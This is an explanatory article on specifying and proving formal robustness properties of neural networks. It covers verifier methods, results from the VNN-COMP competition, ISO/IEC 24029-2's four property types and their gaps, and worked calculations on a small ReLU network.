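# Specifying formal robustness properties for neural networks in standards and verification practice

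## Networks, properties, proofs and assessors

A formal robustness property of a neural network is a precise statement about how the network's outputs behave for every input in a stated set. One example is the statement that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by at most one brightness step never changes the label the classifier gives it. For a given network and photograph, the statement is either true or false, and a computer program can sometimes prove which. Work on such statements belongs to formal methods. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes these as techniques that use logic and mathematics to give rigorous guarantees about software. Aircraft makers already use formal methods on conventional flight software, and certification authorities accept the results.

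Since 2020 researchers have run a yearly competition between programs that prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round. In August 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), which covers four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

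### The network as a function

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Training sets its constants, called weights, which then stay fixed. A verifier therefore treats the network as a function *f* that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph enters as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel.

The formula runs in layers of small units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum *z* through an activation function. Verification researchers work most often with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

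ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A ReLU unit passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer of a classifier returns one score for each class, and a separate rule then picks a class, usually the one with the highest score. In ISO/IEC's formalisation of an image classifier, the network takes pixel intensities and computes a probability for each class, and the output is the label with the highest probability. The rule is a convention that varies between networks, so it has to be checked for each one. In ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, the rule picks the lowest score, as Ladner and colleagues note. Other networks have no such rule because their output is itself the answer, such as an estimate of how long a mechanical part will last.

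The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a network reduces to a single, tractable linear formula as long as every neuron stays on one side of zero. Networks are still hard to analyze because *n* neurons allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of sides. An ACAS Xu network, which is tiny by current standards, has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a number with 91 digits.

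### Properties, distances and regions

A property joins a condition on inputs to a condition on outputs. A network has the property if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition but produces an output that fails the second. Properties can express many kinds of requirements. One benchmark in the competition uses networks that predict how to run a power grid and limits how far their predictions may violate the grid's physical constraints. Another requires a network to return a larger number for the larger of two inputs.

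Robustness is the case where the input condition is closeness to a chosen input. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it by an implication, which with ε for the largest permitted change (the perturbation radius) reads:

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε → *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*₀) give the same label

The formula does not require the label to be correct. A network that classifies an image of a stop sign, and every nearby image, as a speed limit sign satisfies it. A useful robustness property therefore either starts from an input that the network classifies correctly or specifies the correct label.

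The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance changes the property. Two are common. The set of inputs within radius ε of *x*₀ is called a ball, whatever its shape:

L∞ ball: max<sub>*i*</sub> |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*₀<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε

L2 ball: √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*₀<sub>*i*</sub>)²) ≤ ε

Take an image of two grey pixels with brightness 100 and 200, and let ε be 5. The L∞ ball limits the change to each pixel separately, so it contains the image (105, 205). The L2 ball limits the combined change, so it excludes (105, 205), which is √50 or about 7.1 away, but contains (103, 204), which is exactly 5 away. The difference between the two distances can be much larger with more pixels. Changing each of 3,072 values by one step gives an L∞ distance of 1 but an L2 distance of about 55, so a radius is almost meaningless unless the distance is also stated. The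 L∞ ball is more common in verification, partly because it matches a well-known method of attacking classifiers. It is also convenient because it sets a lower and upper limit for every input.

Properties about a ball around a chosen sample are local. ISO/IEC give the example of a correctly classified picture of a car, where every image made by rotating it up to 5 degrees must also get the label "car". They also note the drawback that the guarantee does not extend to other samples, so proving the property around each of a thousand test images does not prove it for the next image.

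A global property covers every input in a region defined without reference to samples, such as all combinations of distance, speed and heading within given ranges for two approaching aircraft. This works well where each input variable has its own meaning. Nobody has comparable limits on pixel values that pick out all pictures of cars, and ISO/IEC say local properties are prevalent because they are easier to specify.

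### Proofs, counterexamples and silence

A test shows how the network behaves on one input, but a ball of real numbers contains infinitely many. Digital images have finitely many variants, but still too many to test. If each of the photograph's 3,072 values may go down a step, stay the same, or go up a step, there are up to 3<sup>3072</sup> variants, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all the inputs at once, much as a line of algebra shows that *x*² + 1 is positive for every real *x* without testing any values.

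A verifier takes a network and a property and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It may return no answer because its approximations were too coarse or because it ran out of time or memory. An assessor then has no grounds for saying that the property holds or that it fails.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Urban and Miné require all formal methods to be sound. This matters because an unsound tool can pass a dangerous network, whereas a sound but incomplete one wastes effort on false alarms. The verification problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with the size of the network, so Meng and colleagues describe a choice between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Many tools gave up completeness, and those that keep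 it can take a long time to run. One team in the 2026 competition ran a leading verifier on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each property, and 2,994 runs ended without an answer, including 14% of the runs for one network.

The competition is a fair measure of the tools' progress. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, solving 94% of the instances. A correct result of either kind earned 10 points, no answer earned zero, and an incorrect result carried a 150-point penalty.

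Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the competition's organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner had one such result and a newcomer had 955. The newcomer's developer acknowledged a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which probably caused many of the 955. Another tool, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds when the sampled range shows no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". An assessor who saw only the verdict could not tell that it came from testing rather than proof.

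Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on a reported counterexample and look at the output. When one of the competition's tools reports a proof, it returns only the verdict, and the organisers usually learn that a verdict is false when a rival tool produces a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks try to make false verdicts easier to detect. SoundnessBench contains properties with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and SAT ReLU consists of problems whose answers its author knew in advance. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

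Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat a network as a function of real numbers, while the network rounds at every step when it runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore describes several well-known verifiers only as "claimed to be" sound.

### How a verifier works

Most leading verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting, a scheme known as branch and bound. Bounding starts from the limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If a neuron's sum cannot fall below zero, ReLU passes it on unchanged; if the sum cannot rise above zero, ReLU returns zero. The verifier can represent both cases exactly. A neuron is unstable if its sum *z* can range from a negative limit *l* to a positive limit *u*. For unstable neurons, the verifier replaces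 the graph of ReLU with the region between two straight lines, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. The upper line runs from (*l*, 0) to (*u*, *u*), and the lower line is α*z*, with a tunable slope α between 0 and 1. The region contains every value the neuron can take and some that it cannot, so the limits at the output are valid but wider than the true range. If the worst output within these limits still meets the property, the proof is finished.

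If not, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the input set into parts or by treating *z* ≥ 0 and *z* < 0 as separate cases for one unstable neuron, and then computes new bounds for each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the stopping rule, under which the property is proved once every part is proved and refuted once any part yields a counterexample. To see why splitting helps, consider a toy network with a single input *x* between −1 and 1, where the correct class leads its rival by *m* = 0.3 + ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and the property is that *m* stays positive. At *x* = 0, the upper line for ReLU(*x*) is at 0.5 and the lower line for ReLU(2*x*) is at 0 whatever its slope, so the lower bound on *m* is no better than −0.2 and the verifier can't decide. Splitting at zero makes both neurons exact, giving *m* = 0.3 + *x* for *x* ≥ 0 and *m* = 0.3 for *x* < 0. Both are positive,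 so the property is proved. However, every split can double the number of parts, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the resulting tree grows exponentially. Much of the research in the field concerns which neuron to split next.

### Standards, guidance and claims

An assessor is the person or body that decides whether the evidence supports a claim about a system. It may be a certification authority, an outside laboratory or a safety team within the company. Standards and official guidance shape what the assessor expects to see. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains that following a standard is voluntary unless a law or regulation refers to it. ISO/IEC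 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, but its users decide how much variation in an output is too much.

Certification guidance is closer to law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *FAQ n.19117* distinguishes binding rules from two kinds of non-binding text, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance describes one way to satisfy a rule, and an applicant who demonstrates compliance that way is presumed to have satisfied it. An applicant may use an alternative, but must then show that it meets the intent of the rule. Guidance material explains and interprets.

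The applicant often ends up giving the assessor an assurance case. ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE define this in their standard 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), as an auditable record that makes a sound and convincing argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, and specifies the context in which the claim is meant to hold. The claim is an assertion about the system, such as that a camera-guided aircraft stays on the taxiway in daylight. The evidence consists of things that someone can inspect, such as test logs, design reviews or the output of a verifier, and a proof, however rigorous, is part of this evidence.

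According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, doubt can concern the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence, the scope of the context, and the inference from supporting claims to the main one. All of these apply to a proof about the taxiing network. The verifier may be unsound, or may have checked a different version of the network from the one on board. The ball around each test image may leave out the glare and shadow that the camera encounters. Even a steady output for every image in the ball does not by itself ensure that the aircraft stays on the tarmac, because its path also depends on its steering, its speed and later images.

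Published guidance on machine learning reflects this distance. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, focus on evidence for the safety of a learned component once engineers have integrated it into a system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a claim about deployment specify the system and model versions, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, and it treats formal results as one kind of support alongside statistical, empirical and operational evidence. Under either document, the assessor must still decide what a proof about a network justifies saying about the product that contains it.

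## What ISO/IEC 24029-2 says about domains and its four properties

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a guide to choosing and applying formal methods. It is intended for developers who have to assess their own networks. Clause 5 describes the domain and the four kinds of property in about five of the document's 23 pages. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, prepared the text with the AI committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. ISO/IEC assign it to the subcommittee's working group on trustworthiness.

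The subcommittee published Part 1 of the series, an overview numbered ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, in 2021. It set out two goals for formal methods, "interpolation stability" and "maximum stable space". Part 2 is more ambitious. ISO/IEC argued in its proposal for Part 2 that a network's performance on some inputs can be a poor guide to its performance on others, and that formal methods can establish properties "proven true on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". The proposal also lists questions for engineers, starting with which property they want and how to translate it into terms that formal methods can prove. Clause 5 helps engineers choose a property but helps much less with translating it, because it contains no formulas.

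ISO and IEC use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. A developer who ignores a "should" can still claim to conform, so the choice of verb matters to an assessor.

### The domain

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any characteristic, numerical or not, that a person or a machine can distinguish. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be that each face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible.

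The attributes shall be clearly defined. The specification of the domain should be sufficient for the system to do its task, and the training data should be representative of the data the network will receive in use. Only clear definition is compulsory, and that requirement was added late. In the draft that national bodies voted on, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), clear attributes were only something a domain needs "to be of practical use". A developer who trains a network on summer photographs for use in winter goes against a recommendation but does not break any requirement in the clause.

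ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Its example is the set of 8-bit colour images with *n* pixels, which has at most 256<sup>3*n*</sup> members because each pixel has three values, each with 256 possible levels.

This is an unusual meaning of "bounded". Mathematicians call the numbers between 0 and 1 bounded because they lie between two limits, although there are infinitely many of them. Verifiers often work with real numbers, and the ball they examine around a photograph is then bounded in the mathematicians' sense but not in ISO/IEC's. A proof for the real-valued ball also covers the 8-bit images inside it, but a counterexample may contain a brightness of 100.4, which no 8-bit image can have. ISO/IEC seem to switch to the ordinary meaning when they recommend that attributes "should be bounded" in a robustness specification.

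A bigger difficulty is that the definition describes the domain through the environment, while a verifier needs conditions on the network's inputs. These are the same for a network that receives distance and speed as numbers, but not for one that receives camera images, because nobody can turn "70% of the face is visible" into limits on pixel values. (Aviation engineers have a separate term, operational design domain, for conditions stated in terms of the world.) ISO/IEC's solution is to let developers verify robustness to environmental changes with "relevant proxy specifications". A small rotation of the image might, for example, stand in for a patient who lies at a slightly different angle in a scanner. Clause 5 has no test for whether a proxy is close enough to the real change, so the assessor has to judge each one.

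In the draft, the sentence just before this one stated that variations such as weather and lighting were "typically not expected to change the neural network's output". The published text replaces "output" with "robustness". The committee may have made the change because the old wording was too strong for some networks, such as a steering network, which ought to respond when the view of the road changes. But the old wording described a property that a verifier could check. The new wording is close to circular, because robustness already means keeping up performance under varying conditions.

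### What each criterion must state

For each property, clause 5 has a description and a criterion, meaning a rule for judging whether the property holds. The obligations are uneven:

| Property | Suitable tasks | What the criterion shall define | What ISO/IEC only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Classification, identification and other decisions | The domain, the space of output values and the stability property expected | Use on domains where the expected behaviour is regular |
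| Sensitivity | Interpolation and regression, where the output is a quantity | The domain and the thresholds to check | No further content |
| Relevance | Tasks that a human can also do, including classification, detection and regression | Nothing specific | The domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating the results |
| Reachability | Control of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment | Nothing specific | That the criterion holds for a given set of initial states |

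ISO/IEC 24029-2 adds that its list of properties is not exhaustive. For instance, the competition benchmark that requires a network to return a larger number for the larger of two inputs does not fit neatly under any of the four.

### Stability

Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A developer can ask a closed question about it, such as whether the variation is under a threshold, or an open-ended one, such as what the largest stable domain is. For a photograph, the closed question might be whether the label stays the same under every change of up to two brightness steps per pixel value, and the open-ended question would be what the largest number of steps is for which this holds.

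A verifier can search for the largest stable radius by checking whether the property holds at one radius after another. If it proves the property at a radius of two steps and finds a counterexample at three, the largest stable radius in whole steps is two. If it returns no answer at three, an assessor can say only that the largest stable radius is at least two.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs to express a stability property. It advises against using one on a chaotic system, where small input differences can rightly produce large output differences, except to compare networks. Stability alone does not make the output correct, and the standard notes that the criterion relies on knowing the expected output in advance, whether from the developer's own knowledge, simulation or a solver.

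The criterion must establish whether the property holds within the domain, and results for a set of examples or for the validation data are not enough. Yet ISO/IEC 24029-2 also describes local properties as the more common kind. The two passages are compatible only if the developer declares the ball around each sample to be the domain. Clause 5 does not forbid this, but it fits the definition poorly, because a ball around one photograph is characterised by pixel values and hardly by attributes of the environment. The claim would also cover far fewer inputs.

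Covering a larger domain with such balls is infeasible for images. A developer would need 86<sup>3072</sup> balls, a number with 5,943 digits, to cover every possible 32-by-32 colour image with balls one brightness step in radius. Nearly all of those images are noise, but nobody has a formula that separates the noise from the photographs. Local proofs therefore cannot show that a stability criterion holds across the domain in which the camera will work.

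### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. The analysis determines the size of this variation and which inputs can influence it, and the developer compares these results with what they already know about how the system should perform. For a network that estimates how many hours a part will last, a sensitivity criterion could be that changing the temperature reading by one degree, anywhere between 20 and 80 degrees, never changes the estimate by more than five hours.

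One could equally call this a stability property. The two definitions mirror each other, and the closed question "is the variation under this threshold?" is the same for both. In practice they differ in emphasis. ISO/IEC 24029-2 recommends stability for decisions and describes sensitivity as especially well suited to quantities. It also notes that sensitivity often allows a direct proof against a ground truth. For example, if the network approximates a known equation, a verifier may be able to prove that its error stays within a limit over the whole domain. An assessor should read the written property and pay little attention to its name.

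The published note to the definition of sensitivity appears to be a mistake. According to the note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs" when input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition. The draft explained that sensitivity "is responding to change when input change is informative". The phrase "less likely" is correct in the neighbouring note on stability, so an editor may have rewritten both notes to one pattern. Anyone who ranked networks by the published note on sensitivity would put them in reverse order.

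At least one other definition picked up an error between the draft and publication. The draft defined "model" as the formal expression of a theory. In the published text, the same words define "model checking", which is a technique for checking whether a model of a system satisfies a requirement. Neither error affects what a criterion must contain, but both are reasons not to settle a dispute by quoting the definitions alone.

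### Relevance

A relevance property specifies how inputs should rank by their impact on each output. To check it, the developer measures the impact of every input, sorts the inputs, and compares the order with the required one. For an image classifier, the most influential pixels might have to lie on a vehicle's wheels. For a network that predicts engine faults, an overheating alarm might have to rank near the top. ISO/IEC includes relevance because a network can perform well for the wrong reasons, and a correct order makes it possible to justify the network's robustness.

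ISO/IEC 24029-2 acknowledges that experts can disagree when they evaluate relevance, unlike stability and sensitivity. Two networks may produce very different orders that are both acceptable. The protocol for comparing them should therefore include a way to resolve conflicting results, and the standard suggests a vote. When people do the checking, the developer can turn their decision into a new requirement and automate later tests as far as possible.

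The clause does not define "impact", and the order of the inputs can depend on the definition. Suppose each extra degree of temperature changes the life estimate by two hours and each extra unit of vibration changes it by one. Temperature then has the larger impact per unit. But if temperature varies by 5 degrees over the domain and vibration by 40 units, temperature can change the estimate by only 10 hours, while vibration can change it by 40. A verifier could prove either order, depending on which measure the developer chose. A vote can settle which order the experts accept, but it does not strengthen the proof. The assessor may report that the network's inputs have a particular order under a particular measure, but needs a separate argument that this order is the right one.

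### Reachability

Stability, sensitivity and relevance concern the network's response to an input, while reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly to control an agent, such as an aircraft. At each step, the agent senses its environment and the network selects an action. The action changes the state of the agent and its environment, which determines the next input. A reachability property specifies either failure states that the agent must avoid, such as a collision, or goal states that it must reach.

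Writing such a property requires an environment model, which describes how an action affects the next state. If the model is deterministic, so that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, the criterion is whether the agent can reach the specified states. If the model is probabilistic, the criterion expresses a probability of reaching them. The developer may choose the initial states in advance or use a formal method to find those for which the criterion holds.

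ISO/IEC's wording for deterministic environments, whether it is "possible" to reach a set of states, suits failures better than goals. A collision is ruled out if no initial state leads to it, but arrival at a goal is guaranteed only if every initial state leads there, not just some. The specification has to make clear whether it means that the states can be reached or that they always will be.

Reachability is the only one of the four properties that directly expresses a safety requirement such as "the aircraft do not collide", and ISO/IEC present this as its advantage. However, a reachability proof also depends on the model of the environment. If the model assumes that a pilot follows every instruction immediately, a proof that two aircraft never collide does not apply to a pilot who takes five seconds to react. Clause 5 requires an environment model but does not require the developer to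 show that it is accurate.

### Comparisons and thresholds

ISO/IEC 24029-2 permits developers to compare networks by stability, sensitivity or relevance, provided that the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. The clause sets no such conditions for reachability, though one would presumably also want the same environment model there.

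These conditions rule out the most obvious abuses, such as comparing a result for small perturbations with a result for large ones, but they do not deal with unfinished proofs. Suppose a verifier checks the same 1,000 images for two networks. For network A, it proves 900 properties and finds counterexamples to the other 100. For network B, it proves 700, finds counterexamples to 50, and runs out of time on 250. The number of properties that hold for network B could be anywhere from 700 to 950, so the comparison does not show which network is more stable, even though it meets all of ISO/IEC's conditions.

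Clause 5 also sets no numerical thresholds, and the numbers in it, such as the 5-degree rotation of a car, belong to examples. A single limit could hardly suit medical scans, aircraft and written text. Without a set threshold, however, "stable according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" means very little by itself. The phrase could describe a network that keeps its label when each pixel changes by one brightness step, or one that keeps it when each pixel changes by forty. An assessor needs the full criterion, including the domain and the expected output, before repeating the claim.

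### The life cycle and the draft Part 3

Clause 7 describes the use of formal methods across a network's life cycle. For design and development, it discusses identifying the features a network recognises and checking separability. For verification and validation, it discusses covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations. The coverage heading refers to "parts" of the domain, so it is closer to the common practice of proving local properties than the stability criterion in clause 5 is. The clause also discusses deployment and monitoring in operation, including for changes in robustness.

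Engineers often adapt a network to new hardware when they deploy it. They may use less precise numbers or reorder the calculations. Either change can alter the outputs, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the adapted one. Subclause 7.4 of Part 2 deals with both changes, according to the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025).

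The draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, defines stability as the ability of a whole AI system to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". Part 2 instead defines it as a property of a neural network that is a matter of degree ("extent"). ISO/IEC describe the concepts in the two documents as only "partly aligned".

The rule for passing differs much more than the definition. In one method in the draft, perturbations are applied to many test inputs, and the system passes if the failure rate is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1% and 40 of 10,000 perturbed images get a different label, the failure rate is 0.4%, so the system counts as robust for that property. But any one of those 40 images is enough to refute a stability property that requires the label to stay the same over a domain containing that image. The same network could be "robust" under Part 3 and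 fail a stability criterion under Part 2, with no error in either assessment.

The draft of Part 3 requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. Clause 5 of Part 2 requires only that a sensitivity criterion define its thresholds, so under Part 2 alone a developer could run the analysis first and then choose a threshold that the network passes.

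In the new draft, ISO/IEC also claim less for formal methods than they did in the original proposal for Part 2. They now associate formal methods with "locally varying conditions" and say that statistical methods can explore such conditions more widely, which is a fair description of current practice with images. They also acknowledge the limits of statistical methods. Tests of reachability can miss sequences of actions that lead to failure, and an analysis of relevance is valid for only one input at a time, so it is hard to generalise across a domain.

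### Status in late 2026

The 2023 text is still the first edition of Part 2, and ISO/IEC list no project to revise it. Part 3 is still a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. Its public enquiry ran from February 2 to March 27, 2026, according to the Greek listing, and the Serbian listing gives April 28 as the close of voting.

Part 2 seems to have stalled before becoming a European standard. In July 2022, the British Standards Institution (BSI)'s version of the draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), had "EN" in its number, which marks a European standard. After the draft was approved, BSI invited comments on a proposal to adopt the text in Europe, *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The last recorded step for the European version, prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2, is the close of a preliminary review on January 10, 2023, and BSI's published edition has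 no "EN" in its number. Denmark, Norway, India and Australia have adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged as a national standard, and CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 in December 2023.

European adoption matters because of the European Union's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC are developing standards to support the Act, including on robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal has published one of these standards, a company that follows it gains a legal presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the 24029 series among the main international standards on AI but not among the main European ones, either published or in development. A company that meets every "shall" in ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore gains useful evidence about its network but no presumption of conformity.

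## The four properties written as formulas and checked on a small network

Since ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives no formulas for its four properties, a developer who wants a proof has to write them, and that means settling questions the standard leaves open, such as which distance to use. The answers can decide whether a network passes. A network small enough to check by hand makes this easy to see:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

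The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, *y*. Suppose it assigns class A when *y* is above 0.3 and class B otherwise. At the sample (0.8, 0.2), the first hidden neuron returns 0.6 and the second returns 0, so *y* = 0.6 and the class is A. Unless stated otherwise, the domain *D* is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around this sample, so *x*₁ runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and *x*₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

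### Stability

For a classifier, the stability formula is:

for all *x* in *D*, the class of *f*(*x*) is *c*

On the small network, this means that *y* is above 0.3 for every input in *D*. (A query file usually contains the opposite, a search for an input in *D* with *y* ≤ 0.3.)

The easiest proof uses interval arithmetic, which *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes as one of the simplest ways to bound a network's output. The sum in the first neuron ranges from 0.4, at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.3, to 0.8 at the opposite corner. The sum in the second neuron lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.2. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0.4 and 1.0. Since 0.4 is above 0.3, the network is stable on *D*.

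The true range is only 0.4 to 0.8. The first neuron returns 0.8 only if *x*₂ = 0.1, and the second returns 0.2 only if *x*₂ = 0.3, but interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same *x*₂. This does not change the result here because stability depends only on the lower limit.

*D* is a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit for each input. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out that boxes can describe both the surroundings of a sample and a global region, so one formula covers local and global properties. But a box may contain few inputs of interest. In language tasks, the ball around one sentence's numerical encoding may contain no other valid sentence, in which case a proof of stability there covers only one real input.

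"Stable over a domain" could also mean that every input in the domain has the same class as all its neighbours within some distance ε. A domain with more than one class hardly ever meets this condition. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that any two regions with different classes would need a strip between them where either class is acceptable. On the small network, (0.66, 0.34) gives *y* = 0.32 and class A, while (0.64, 0.36) gives *y* = 0.28 and class B. However small ε is, some pair of neighbours will lie on opposite sides of the boundary. To cover a large domain, a developer therefore has to divide it into regions with one expected class each, or exempt the inputs near a boundary.

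If the output is a quantity, the formula needs a tolerance δ:

for all *x* in *D*, ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ δ

Some developers also apply this formula to a classifier's class scores, but keeping the scores within a tolerance is a different property from keeping the correct label. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained eight small image classifiers, four on clothing and four on traffic signs, and checked them with the verifier Marabou. The clothing network trained to limit how fast its output changes kept its scores within the tolerance throughout the ball for 100% of the test images, but kept the correct label throughout the ball for only 34%. For the traffic-sign network trained in the same way, the figures were 97% and 4.5%.

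Two differences between the formulas could explain these gaps. First, when two classes are nearly tied, a small change in the scores can change the label. Second, the label formula in the experiment refers to the true label, while the tolerance formula refers to the network's own output at the sample, so a network that is consistently wrong fails the label formula. Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's own output as the reference because it keeps accuracy and robustness separate.

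### The largest stable radius

Verification researchers usually narrow ISO/IEC's question about the largest stable domain to the largest radius around one sample. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it in terms of failures:

ε\* = the greatest lower bound of all radii ε at which some *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε violates the property

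On the small network, the worst input at radius ε is the corner (0.8 − ε, 0.2 + ε), where the second neuron returns 0 and *y* = 0.6 − 2ε. At ε = 0.15, *y* falls to 0.3, so ε\* = 0.15. The network is stable at every radius below 0.15 but not at 0.15, because the corner (0.65, 0.35) gives exactly 0.3, which is class B. An assessor should therefore write "below 0.15", not "up to and including 0.15". In the L2 distance, ε\* is about 0.21.

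A verifier can find ε\* by binary search. Suppose it has a proof at 0.1 and a counterexample at 0.2. It tries 0.15 and finds a counterexample, then tries 0.125, 0.1375 and 0.14375 and proves the property each time. After these four queries, ε\* lies between 0.14375 and 0.15. The search is much harder on real networks. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using a small fully connected network from the verification competition. Their method, which reuses information from queries at larger radii, finished for 185 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the standard method.

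Even an exact radius answers only part of ISO/IEC's question, because a ball around a sample need not be the largest stable region. *LEVIS* (2024) reverses the usual task by searching for the largest region of inputs that a verifier can confirm. The small network assigns class A to every input with *x*₁ above 0.65 and *x*₂ from 0 to 1. This strip is far larger than the ball, which stops growing when its corner reaches (0.65, 0.35). "Largest" has no definite meaning until the developer chooses a shape and decides whether the region must be centred on the sample.

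### Sensitivity

According to ISO/IEC, developers usually express a sensitivity criterion as a "threshold of variation". There are at least two ways to write this:

for all *x* in *D*, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *t*

for all *x* and *x*′ in *D*, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *t*

The first formula limits how far the output moves from its value at the sample, and the second limits the difference between any two outputs. Here *y* is 0.6 at the sample and ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, so it moves by at most 0.2 from its value at the sample, but two outputs can differ by 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the network satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

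The first formula is true, but interval arithmetic alone can't prove it. The threshold requires *y* to stay between 0.3 and 0.9, and interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1.0. Splitting on the sign of the second neuron's sum doesn't help by itself, because in the half where the sum is positive, the neurons still have upper limits of 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0.

The proof succeeds if the verifier also keeps the formula symbolic. Where the second sum is positive, *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 2*x*₁ − 1, so *x*₂ cancels and *y* lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Where the second sum is negative, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which lies in the same range.

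Linear bounds prove the property without splitting, but only narrowly. The upper bounding line for the second ReLU is 0.5*z* + 0.1, where *z* is the neuron's sum. This gives *y* ≤ 1.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.4, which is at most 0.9. If the developer had chosen a threshold of 0.25, which the network also meets, the linear bound would have been too loose and the verifier would have had to split.

#### Lipschitz bounds

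A third way to write sensitivity limits the rate of change. A function has a Lipschitz bound *L* on a domain if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for all *x* and *x*′ in the domain

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such *L*. For a ReLU network, one finds it from the slopes of the linear pieces. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that the way of measuring the slope must match the distance between inputs. For the L∞ distance, it is the sum of the absolute slopes in each input. The pieces of the small network on *D* are *x*₁ − *x*₂, with slopes 1 and −1, and 2*x*₁ − 1, with slopes 2 and 0. Both sums are 2, and no piece elsewhere is steeper, so the Lipschitz constant is 2.

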